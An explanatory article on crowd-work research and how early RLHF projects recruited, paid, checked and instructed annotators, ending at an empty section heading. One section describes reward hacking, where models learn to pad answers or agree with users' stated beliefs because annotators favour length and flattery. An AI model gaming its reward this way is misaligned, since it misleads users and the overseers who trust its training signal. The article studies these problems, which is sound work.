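# Crowd-work research and the collection of human feedback for training AI models

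## Background: crowd work, the research on it, and training on human preferences

Crowd work is paid work that a person or organisation gives out online to many people, usually in small pieces and through a platform. Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues call the paying side the requester in *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013), and the term is still used. From about 2008 researchers used crowd work to collect judgements in bulk, such as how similar two words are, what emotion a headline conveys, or what a photograph shows. Since 2017 AI developers have also paid people to compare two outputs of a model and say which is better, then trained the model towards the outputs that people choose. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shares most of its practical problems with crowd work, such as deciding whom to ask, how to word the question, what to pay, and how to catch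 careless answers.

### One task, from posting to payment

The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, named after an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden in its cabinet. Amazon launched the platform in late 2005, and it once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). It closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

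A task in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) shows how the platform worked. Workers rated from 0 to 10 how similar the words were in each of 30 pairs, which ranged from "boy" and "lad" to "noon" and "string". As requesters, the researchers wrote the form, offered two cents for all 30 ratings, and asked for ten different workers. They could also have restricted the task to people who had passed a short test, or whose earlier work requesters had mostly approved. Each worker found the task in a list, accepted it, filled in the form before a timer ran out, and submitted it. The ten workers returned all 300 ratings less than 11 minutes after the task was posted.

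Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, as they stood in 2026, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject submitted work. The worker was paid once the requester approved the work, and the requester could add a bonus. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* allowed rejection only for "good cause", but Amazon did not settle disputes about what counted as good cause. A rejection cancelled the payment and lowered the worker's approval rate, which was most of what later requesters could see of that person's record. The requester owned the answers as soon as the worker had done the task. Amazon also charged the requester a fee, which Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page lists as 20% of the reward, plus another 20% for tasks with ten or more workers, with a minimum of one cent per worker. At those rates the word-pair task would have cost 20 cents in wages and 10 cents in fees.

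### Who studied it

Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is a research field that studies how people work together through computers. Crowd work suited the field well because workers and requesters never meet and interact only through the platform's forms, ratings and messages. The *Call for Papers* for the 2026 CSCW conference still lists crowdsourcing as a topic.

Several fields besides CSCW took an interest in crowd work. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who design and test interfaces, wanted cheap test users, and researchers in language processing wanted labelled text. A third group used the term "human computation" for systems in which a program hands a person the steps it cannot do itself. *A report on the Human Computation Workshop (HComp 2009)*, by Ipeirotis, Chandrasekar and colleagues, describes that group's first meeting, in Paris in June 2009. From 2013 the group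 had its own conference, HCOMP. The preface to the first proceedings, published by AAAI (2013), an association for AI research, lists human-computer interaction, CSCW, economics and AI as the most closely related fields. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025) reviews the 250 papers that the conference published between 2013 and 2024. Early work focused mainly on quality control, along with labelling, task design and incentives.

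The reason for that preoccupation goes back to 2008, when two groups using Mechanical Turk got seemingly opposite results because the quality of the work depended a great deal on the task. Aniket Kittur and colleagues ran user studies in which people judged the quality of Wikipedia articles. As Oppenlaender and colleagues recount, almost half the responses were uninformative because they were empty, unconstructive or pasted in from elsewhere. Kittur's group got good results once they added questions that tested whether the worker had done the reading. Snow and colleagues got answers close to those of experts. They used only multiple-choice questions and questions answered with a number in a fixed range, and gave examples wherever they could.

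### How many non-experts match one expert

Snow and colleagues chose five language tasks that already had expert labels and collected ten answers to every item. In the emotion task, which gave their most detailed results, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive the headline was overall. Six experts had rated the same headlines. The study used correlation to measure how closely one rater's numbers rose and fell with the experts' average, where 1 is a perfect match. Across the six emotions, a single expert's correlation with the other five was 0.58, compared with 0.42 for a single worker.

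The next step was to average the ratings of two workers, then three, and so on up to ten, to see how many workers it took for the average to do as well as one expert.

| Rating | One expert | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Overall tone | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
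| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | more than 10 |

Four workers were enough when all seven ratings were pooled, and this is the figure people usually remember. The variation between ratings is at least as informative, since two workers were enough for anger but ten were too few for fear. Averaging works because some workers rate too high where others rate too low, so their errors partly cancel. If all the workers make the same error, adding more of them doesn't remove it from the average.

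The other tasks gave similar results. On the word pairs, ten workers' ratings correlated with the reference ratings at 0.952, compared with 0.958 in an earlier laboratory study. Workers also chose which of three senses the word "president" had in a passage. The majority differed from the expert label in one of 177 cases, by nine votes to one, and in that case the expert label was wrong. All 21,690 labels together cost $25.82.

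Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotion ratings. For five of the seven, the program did better when trained on one worker's rating per headline than on a single expert's ratings. They hypothesized that the program learns an individual expert's slant, whereas labels from many workers mix different slants together. This was an early hint that a trained model takes on the habits of the people who labelled its data.

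### From cheap labels to the people who made them

By 2013 crowd work had become an industry, and in *The Future of Crowd Work* Kittur and colleagues asked what it would take for them to want their own children to work in it. Kittur told Carnegie Mellon (2013) that the question came to him when his daughter was born. The paper sets out twelve areas for research, from workflow and quality control to reputation and motivation. It draws on comments from 100 experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, who received $2 each.

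Kittur and colleagues put the share of poor submissions on Mechanical Turk at 30% or more. They granted that some workers cheat, and one survey respondent warned that people agree on wrong answers in advance to fool checks based on consensus. But they called it a myth that bad work comes mostly from lazy or dishonest people. They had seen many tasks with incomplete instructions or broken forms, as well as trap questions whose "correct" answer was more a matter of opinion than the requester realised, so that careful workers lost their pay. Their evidence was their own experience and an informal survey, so they could not show how much of the bad work each cause accounted for.

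One of the twelve areas was "crowds guiding AIs", the use of crowd answers to train algorithms. This area appealed to workers least, which Kittur and colleagues found understandable because the workers might be training their own replacements. They proposed that researchers model the biases people bring to their answers instead of simply treating the answers as the truth.

*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) went further in asking the workers themselves. The Mechanical Turk workers it surveyed wanted more examples and more detailed instructions, and nearly half wanted to know more about what their labels were for. Many also said they would refuse tasks that paid below a certain level. First-person accounts also describe how people came to do this work, which surveys of task design leave out. Kauffman took it up full time in 2015, when illness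 kept her at home. Krista Pawloski, whose account appears in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, began in 2008 while on maternity leave. People who need paid work that they can do at home are not a random sample of the public. This may matter a good deal when they judge which of two answers is better, though it hardly matters when they label which sense "president" has in a sentence.

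According to Oppenlaender and colleagues, HCOMP researchers gradually turned from crowd work to fairness, explanation and human-AI decision-making, starting in 2018. By 2023 the words "crowd" and "worker" no longer appeared together in the conference's titles and abstracts. During those years, AI developers came to depend on paid judgements more than ever.

### From two answers to a trained model

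Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Someone has to supply the rule that sets the reward. In a game, the score may serve as the reward, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern solution to this problem to two 2011 papers that inferred the goal from comparisons between behaviours. The name RLHF came into use roughly a decade later.

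For a language model, the process starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain to a ten-year-old why ice floats. The model writes two answers. Answer A is short and compares the ice to a cork. Answer B is longer and relies on the word "density" without explaining it. An annotator, who is paid to judge the answers, reads both and picks A. Many records of such choices make up the preference data.

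In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to which answer won before training. He also points out that both answers may be wrong, since the winner only has to be better than the other.

Next the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

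P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 annotators should choose A. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores does not change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If most annotators chose B, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

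In the last step, developers train the original model further. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person needs to look at these answers, so a limited set of human choices can steer training on a far larger number of outputs, which makes the method affordable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its original version. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but the annotators' choices still determine what the model is trained to do.

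Human preference data is no longer cheap. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators for AI developers, at about $500,000. The data is also mostly secret. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Why faults in the judgements grow

Enough wrong labels in an ordinary labelled dataset make the trained system less accurate, roughly in proportion to their number. The formula shows why errors have less even effects in RLHF.

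Careless annotators weaken the training signal. Suppose attentive annotators choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If one comparison in five instead comes from someone clicking at random, the better answer wins 82% of the time and the difference shrinks to 1.5. The developer has to buy more comparisons to detect the smaller difference clearly, but the better answer still scores higher and training still moves the model in the right direction.

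A consistent leaning has a different effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is twice as long, and annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to add 0.4 points for each doubling of length. This is less than the 2.2 points for real quality, but length is easier to add, and it can be added to any answer on any subject. Since training reinforces whatever raises the score, a 60–40 leaning among annotators can produce a model that pads nearly everything it writes. The reward model may also extend the pattern to lengths that no annotator ever judged. At 0.4 points per doubling, an answer eight times as long gains 1.2 points and has a predicted win rate of 77%.

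The figures are invented, but the mechanism is well known as reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how far human feedback solves this problem, because a model can also learn to exploit errors in human judgement. Lambert lists length, formatting habits and agreement with the user's stated beliefs among the biases that pass from annotators to models. He considers the first two easier to detect and correct. This kind of flattery is harder because it also sways annotators, and their instructions seldom mention it.

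The older research helps only partly with preference comparisons. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024) write in *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* that most methods of quality control assume a short list of possible answers and a single true one. A preference comparison has only two possible answers, but often no single true one. Snow and colleagues could say that four workers equal one expert because they had the experts' ratings to measure against. To make a similar comparison for the two explanations of floating ice, someone would first have to decide whose choice counts as the right one.

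## What the first preference-data projects took from crowd-work research

In the earliest preference-data projects, the researchers usually treated their own choice as the right one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgement. They could not judge enough summaries themselves, so they hired annotators to choose as they would have chosen. A requester on Mechanical Turk is in much the same position, because he or she has an answer in mind and needs many strangers to supply it. By 2020 crowd-work researchers had studied that position for more than a decade. It is less clear how much of their work reached the AI developers, who described their practices in fair detail in their papers but seldom explained where those practices came from.

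### How the teams found and managed annotators

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots to move and a program to play Atari video games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and pressed an arrow key for the clip in which better things happened. Other keys marked a tie or "can't tell". The instructions gave a rule for each task. For one robot, contractors were told to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For the Atari games, they had to play the game themselves for five minutes before judging it. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and judged a pair of clips every three to five seconds, so 5,000 answers took roughly five hours. The team calculated that this labor would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

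The team did not report how they recruited these contractors or whether they checked the answers. Their training formula assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The team also used the games' scores to simulate a perfect annotator who always picks the higher-scoring clip. On most games, training on human answers worked as well as training on the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often only as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggested human error, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work as possible reasons. They did not report repeating items or including items with known answers, which would have let them distinguish these causes.

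In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text and hired a vendor, Scale AI, to do the annotation. Annotators read an excerpt and chose the best of four continuations, or read an article or Reddit post and chose the best of four summaries. The model kept training while the answers came in, so Scale had to return them quickly, which made quality control harder. By the time Scale identified a careless annotator, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The model trained on the summary choices mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, which the annotators liked but the researchers had not wanted.

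Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that project, switched to collecting answers in large batches between rounds of training and dealing with the annotators directly. They recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and the vendors Scale AI and Lionbridge, paid annotators by the hour, and built their own website for the work.

By 2021, comparing two model answers could take an annotator ten minutes. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Before choosing between two answers, annotators could rate how trustworthy the references were and mark how well they supported each claim. For most of the project, the team required these extra steps only 10% of the time. At ten minutes each, the 21,548 comparisons come to about 3,600 hours of work. The team knew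 that such long tasks went against the usual advice to keep labelling quick and repeatable, but they saw no straightforward way to split the work into much simpler tasks. Five of their 56 contractors supplied about half of the data.

OpenAI's next large project, InstructGPT (2022), trained GPT-3 to follow many kinds of written instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test, and kept the team small so that researchers and contractors could talk to each other easily.

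The table covers these five projects. "Not stated" means that the team's paper does not report what the team did on that point.

| Project | Source of annotators | Number | Basis of pay | Labels per item | Checks | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors, source not stated | More than 4 | Not stated | Not stated | None reported | Not stated |
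| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Freelancers working for Scale AI | Not stated | Not stated | Five for 5% of items | Gold questions, removal of weak annotators | 38% (sentiment) and 46% (Reddit summaries), choosing among four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | At least 36 | Hourly | Usually one | Paid training, shared items, comparison with researchers | 72%, choosing between two |
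| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Upwork, Surge AI | 56 | Hours worked | Not stated, apart from about 100 shared tasks | Paid trial, manual review, shared tasks | 73%, counting a tie against a choice as half |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Upwork, Scale AI | About 40 | Not stated | Usually one | Screening test, training | 73% |

Two of the headcounts are minimums taken from the papers' acknowledgements. Christiano and colleagues thank four contractors by name "and other contractors", and Stiennon and colleagues name 36. Ziegler and colleagues describe their agreement figures of 38% and 46% inconsistently. Their main text gives them as agreement between authors and annotators, but their appendix gives them as agreement between annotators. The table follows the appendix because it lists all the pairings side by side.

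Apart from the first, the preference-data projects look rather unlike the crowd work of 2008. Snow and colleagues posted a task, accepted whoever came, and averaged ten quick answers. The later OpenAI teams worked with a few dozen people for months and usually collected one answer to each comparison. They relied more on choosing and training the right people than on errors cancelling out.

Anthropic, another AI developer, took a different approach to instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In one task, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the better of two replies at each step of the conversation. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. About once a week, the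 team gave the crowdworkers newly trained models to work with. Because the definitions were so loose, a crowdworker who disagreed with a researcher had not necessarily made a mistake, so agreement with the researchers is a weaker measure of quality here than it was for summaries.

### What the reference lists contain

The reference lists for the five projects in the table include no studies of crowd work, from CSCW or elsewhere, so the most direct sign of borrowing is absent.

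The cited works closest to crowd-work research come from several fields. Christiano and colleagues cite a paper from a human-computer interaction conference about a website where people evolved pictures together. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues on the reliability of human feedback for training language systems. Stiennon and colleagues cite a different 2018 paper by Kreutzer, on user feedback in machine translation. To support their choice of comparisons over scores, they also cite a 2019 paper on how to word questions when people evaluate chatbots. Nakano and colleagues cite a political science review of how the framing of an issue affects opinion and a medical review of people's tendency to over-trust automated systems. The InstructGPT paper cites a paper on crowdsourcing instructions, but for the use of those instructions in teaching models to handle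 new tasks.

The teams named some of their sources. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. In that paper's experiments, a statistical model generated the "human" answers. The practice of asking which of two options is better therefore reached AI training partly through research that had no human annotators to manage. Simulated annotators don't need instructions or get bored, which may help explain why these papers discuss recruitment, training and checking mostly in their appendices.

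Missing citations are weak evidence, though, that researchers didn't know about a piece of work. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that training AI on human judgement raises questions about how people reason and where their biases lie, and that only experiments with people can settle them. They proposed experiments in which people stand in for the AI systems, so that the work could start before the systems were good enough. Irving also co-wrote the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. It cites an earlier paper of his, on debate between AI systems, but not the call for social scientists, which he almost certainly knew about.

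The teams also knew about crowd-work platforms. Stiennon and colleagues mention Mechanical Turk when they explain why they built their own website. Machine-learning papers generally cite work that bears on the algorithm, so a team could easily have used research on task design without citing it. A citation would not have proved much more, since authors also cite work that had no effect on their own.

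All five projects involved OpenAI, the first together with DeepMind, and Paul Christiano was an author on the first three, so their reference lists are not five separate observations. The lists do show that these researchers did not think they had to relate their annotation work to the crowd-work literature, or that reviewers would expect them to. Readers who followed the references would not have found that literature.

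### What the vendor supplied

Scale AI's quality control, which Ziegler and colleagues describe in an appendix, resembled established crowd-work practice much more closely. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted annotators, who labelled a large number of items. The items on which several of them agreed became gold questions, which Scale mixed in with the real ones it gave to freelancers. Scale kept a running statistical estimate, which it called a confidence model, of how well each freelancer did on the gold questions. The less certain the estimate was for a particular kind of item, the more Scale could vary the mix of questions to improve it. Freelancers who did badly on the gold questions lost access to the work.

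This is a more elaborate version of what Kittur's group did in 2008, when they fixed their Wikipedia study by adding questions with checkable answers. A vendor can pass on such a method to customers who have never read about it and may not even see it, since Scale did not normally show customers these details.

The match proves that the practice reached a preference-data project, but not that Scale got it from research. A company that sells labelled data has good reason to test its workers, and Scale could have learned how from its own losses, a competitor or a new employee.

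Buying the method from a vendor also had a weakness. The right answer to a gold question was whatever the trusted annotators agreed on, so if they read the task differently from the researchers, anyone who shared their reading would still pass. Scale sometimes compared answers with a few labels from the researchers, but annotators and researchers still disagreed about what made a good summary. The agreement figures only slightly support this explanation. On Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, but on positive and happy continuations they agreed with each other 38% of the time and with the researchers 44% of the time. The annotators' preference for copied sentences is better evidence. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate.

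The gold questions had a second problem, specific to training a model. They came from the original model's output, so at first nobody could tell them from real items. As training changed the model's writing, the real items began to look different, and an attentive freelancer could then have worked out which answers counted towards their record.

### What the teams learned from their own failures

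An accident in the 2019 project shows what can go wrong when annotators have no way to alert the researchers. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write positive text, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever annotators rated worst. The instructions told annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The annotators rated this output as instructed, which made the problem worse. The researchers were asleep and found out when the training had finished. Afterwards they suggested giving every annotator a way to stop the process, modelled on the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

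In the next project, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their annotators. They first did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. New annotators were paid to train on a shared set of items, and for some items they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators stayed on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

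The researchers stayed in contact with the annotators once the real work began. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare annotators and show them where they disagreed. Annotators could ask questions and discuss hard cases with each other in a chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasionally made one-to-one video calls. Most batches included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary, so that the researchers could detect changes in the annotators' standards over time. They dismissed the lowest performers.

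Much of this addresses a problem that Kittur and colleagues described in 2013. They argued that incomplete instructions and unclear tasks cause much of the bad work that requesters blame on workers. Stiennon and colleagues give a different reason for their changes. They quote an acknowledgment in the 2019 paper that researchers and annotators had different notions of quality, and present closer contact with annotators as one of two remedies.

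The remedies seem to have worked. The raw agreement figures are hard to compare, because annotators chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020. A common correction measures how far agreement rises above chance, as a share of the most it could rise:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Reddit summaries in 2019, two annotators agreed 46% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.28 (0.21 / 0.75). In 2020, annotators agreed 72% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%, so the corrected figure was 0.44. The researchers' corrected agreement with each other hardly changed, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020. The annotators therefore went from well below the researchers' level to about the same level, on a task that the researchers themselves found difficult.

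The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and selections of posts, and some pairs of summaries are much harder to judge than others. In the 2020 project, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the annotator and the kind of pair. The team also introduced batches and closer contact at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

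The 2020 project is ambiguous evidence about whether the team borrowed from crowd-work research. The team had a failure, diagnosed it and fixed it, which fits independent rediscovery well. But sensible people with the same problem will often arrive at the same solution whether or not they have read about it. Stronger evidence would be the team's own recollections or an arbitrary detail shared by both groups, such as an odd threshold or an unusual term, but the published papers contain neither.

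It is easier to show that practices passed from one OpenAI project to the next. Nakano and colleagues also ran a paid trial and gave every annotator about 100 tasks that the researchers had already completed. They surveyed their contractors three times and asked, among other things, which shortcuts people had found to work faster. Asking is an easy way to learn about the kind of habit that had gone unnoticed in 2019. InstructGPT kept the chat room and the training. Annotators may also have brought some of the experience with them, since six of the contractors whom Stiennon and colleagues thank by name appear in the acknowledgements for InstructGPT.

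In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT team suggested that annotators might edit a model's answers or write critiques of them, and called the design of interfaces for such feedback "an interesting human-computer interaction problem". Some of this was new, because nobody in 2008 had to design a form for critiquing a model's fluent answers. But the team wrote as if the problem were unexplored, and their paper cites none of the earlier work on how to design tasks for paid annotators.

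### How the public record thinned

Developers published less about their annotators after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what leading AI developers make public about their alignment work, shows how little they now disclose. Lambert has also observed that no open model has come with its full human preference data and collection methods. The five projects in the table are therefore better evidence of how preference data collection began than of how companies do it now.

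The early teams were fairly open about their instructions compared with many academic researchers. All five published at least an excerpt, and the Christiano and Ziegler teams printed theirs in full. Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in language-processing papers and found that the papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported any training for only 18.7% and released guidelines for 34.1%.

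These are rates of reporting, so some of the teams that mention no training may well have provided it. Missing guidelines are a more serious loss, because someone reusing a dataset can often guess roughly who the annotators were from the platform's name, but not whether the instructions told them to penalize copying.

### What the makers of a dataset should disclose

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Díaz and colleagues, is a framework of questions for people who build datasets from annotators' answers. The questions cover task formulation, annotator selection, platform choice, and the analysis, release and upkeep of the data. The early projects show which answers to these questions would matter most for preference data.

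A dataset needs to include every version of the task instructions, with dates. The InstructGPT team changed its instructions as the project went on. It told annotators to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Someone who saw only the evaluation instructions would misread the training data. The dataset also needs worked examples because, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, written instructions alone do not fully define the task. They gave Scale about 50 to 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves.

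The makers of a preference dataset should report how many annotators took part and how unevenly they shared the work. Nakano and colleagues used 56 contractors, but five of them supplied half the data, so the total suggests a broader range of opinion than the team collected. Makers should also report how they selected annotators, how much they paid them and on what basis. If they removed annotators for disagreeing with the researchers, agreement among the rest will look higher than it would have in the original group.

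The amount of human work is harder to report when a vendor collects the labels. Ziegler and colleagues note that Scale discarded the work of poor annotators and used other answers for quality control, so annotators did more work than the reported number of labels shows. On short training runs, the unreported work could easily exceed the reported work. A developer who wants to publish these figures has to ask the vendor for them, preferably before signing the contract.

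The data should include each person's answer under an anonymous code, along with ties, skipped items and confidence ratings. Teams often collect more than they use, and another researcher might need what they left out. For some comparisons, Nakano and colleagues collected separate ratings of coherence, support and other aspects, but they trained only on the final choice and treated "much better" and "better" as the same answer. Reports of agreement should state the number of options, how ties were treated and what kind of items were compared, because 46% and 72% are easy to misread without those details.

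Full disclosure can conflict with annotators' privacy, particularly in small teams. Stiennon and colleagues published an anonymous survey of 21 annotators in which several nationalities appear at 5%, or one person each. The same paper thanks 36 contractors by name. Each disclosure was reasonable, but together they could let a reader guess who gave which answers. A team that plans to release individual judgements should decide before the work starts what it will publish about its annotators, and tell them when it recruits them.

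## Recruiting, screening and training annotators

Deciding whose judgement the model should learn from is harder than telling annotators what the team will publish about them. A team makes much of that decision when it chooses where to recruit and whom to turn away.

### Where annotators come from

Recruiting an open crowd through a platform such as Mechanical Turk is fast and brings in many different people. When Bai and colleagues used both Mechanical Turk and Upwork, the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. But a requester knows very little about these workers. Bai's team mostly used workers in the United States who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which is given for a strong record. When they tried the wider Mechanical Turk population, their spot checks suggested considerably lower quality.

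A small trained team takes far more of the researchers' time per person. It suits tasks whose instructions leave a lot open, because annotators can ask what the researchers meant. A vendor handles recruiting and can expand quickly, but the developer then depends on the vendor's idea of a good annotator. Nakano and colleagues started WebGPT with ten freelancers from Upwork and then turned to the vendor Surge AI, whose 46 contractors supplied about three quarters of the data. Professionals such as lawyers and programmers usually cost the most per hour, but they can notice errors that others would miss.

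### Approval ratings as a filter

On an open platform, the cheapest way to screen workers is to rely on other requesters' experience of them. Mechanical Turk let requesters set a minimum approval rate, and many chose 95%. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes two experiments from 2014 by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti that supported this threshold. In the first, workers above and below 95% filled in personality questionnaires. Some also got trick questions, such as one about favourite sports, with an instruction to skip it hidden in a long text. About 97% of the high-rated workers passed all of them, compared with 66% of the low-rated. The trick questions made no difference to how consistent the high-rated workers' answers were.

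The second experiment compared high-rated workers with fewer than 100 approved tasks to those with more than 500. The experienced group gave more consistent answers. Peer and colleagues therefore advised requesters to ask for a 95% approval rate and 500 approved tasks. They had also wanted low-rated workers in this experiment but found no more than 30 in ten days, which in hindsight suggested that the approval-rate threshold would exclude few workers.

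The filter later stopped working, as Peer and colleagues had warned it might. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) gives a likely reason. Universities usually expect researchers to pay everyone who completes a study, so inattentive people and automated accounts seldom have their work rejected. By 2022 the company CloudResearch, which gave researchers access to Mechanical Turk through its own website, had assessed about 165,000 workers itself and blocked about 65,000 of them. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, examined how well this vetting worked, but several of them worked for CloudResearch.

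*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) gave the same survey to about 500 people or more from each of five sources. The researchers had no ties to any of the companies. On Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific, another platform for recruiting research participants, they required a 95% approval rate and 100 completed surveys. They counted respondents as good if they failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, wrote nothing meaningless in the comment box, said their own data were worth using, and shared no account, internet address or location with another participant.

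| Source | Good respondents | Cost per good respondent | Correlation between answers to a question asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 26.4% | $4.36 | 0.54 |
| CloudResearch | 62.0% | $2.00 | 0.87 |
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 | 0.87 |
| Qualtrics panels | 53.2% | $8.17 | 0.88 |
| Psychology students | 52.8% | Course credit only | 0.69 |

The CloudResearch result is the most informative because its participants were also Mechanical Turk workers. Many careful people were still on the platform, but the approval rate no longer identified them. The definition of a good respondent is strict, and much of the gap comes from its rule that respondents must not share a location. Only 53% of the Mechanical Turk participants met that rule, compared with about 90% on CloudResearch and Prolific, and people can share a location for innocent reasons. But Mechanical Turk also ranks last on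 the correlations in the last column, which don't depend on the rule.

Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested the 95% rule. In 2024 they recruited one group with no conditions, one with an approval rate of at least 95%, and one of Masters. One of the five attention checks was the statement that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. At least 90% of the Masters passed all five, compared with fewer than 20% of each of the other groups. They also asked each person every question in two wordings and correlated the two sets of answers. The average correlation was about 0.7 for Masters and no more than about 0.2 for the others, and the 95% rule made no significant difference. They repeated the study with a different questionnaire and got similar results.

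All these studies used surveys, so their percentages don't apply to comparisons of model outputs. But they show that a screening rule can lose its value while requesters keep using it. Shimoni and Axelrod found that about a quarter of the psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk still relied on a threshold of about 95%. A vendor's internal ratings could lose their value in the same way if its customers rarely complained.

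### What workers thought of the rules

These results favor requiring the Masters qualification, but workers objected to it more often than to any other rule. In the survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 55.9% of respondents called it unreasonable, because Amazon had reportedly stopped granting it. One worker said that nobody had received it since 2019. If that is right, the Masters of 2024 did so well partly because they had kept up a good record for at least five years, and requesters who required the qualification were drawing careful workers from a closed pool. Masters were also older, with an average age of 45 in Shimoni and Axelrod's main experiment, compared with 33 or 34 in the other groups.

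Huang, Fleisig and Klein, who ran the survey, advised requesters to drop the Masters rule and ask for a 98% approval rate, the median of the rates workers thought reasonable. This would have been fairer to newcomers but probably wouldn't have kept careless workers out. The survey itself required a 97% approval rate, and they still had to discard 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

Workers reasonably objected that stricter approval-rate thresholds shut out many careful beginners. A single rejection lowers the rate of someone with 50 completed tasks to 98%, while someone with 5,000 tasks can have 50 rejections and still meet a 99% threshold. The 99% rule may still have improved the data. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jonathan Kummerfeld, which found that requiring a 99% approval rate and about 2,500 approved tasks worked better than lower limits.

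Recruiters also have reason to check what applicants tell them. About half of the survey's respondents said that questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, and 32% said so about education, often because they considered such questions an invasion of privacy. These figures are rough, because the sample was small and consisted of the first US workers to take the task, but they are high enough to make a self-reported degree poor evidence of expertise.

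### Trial tasks and training

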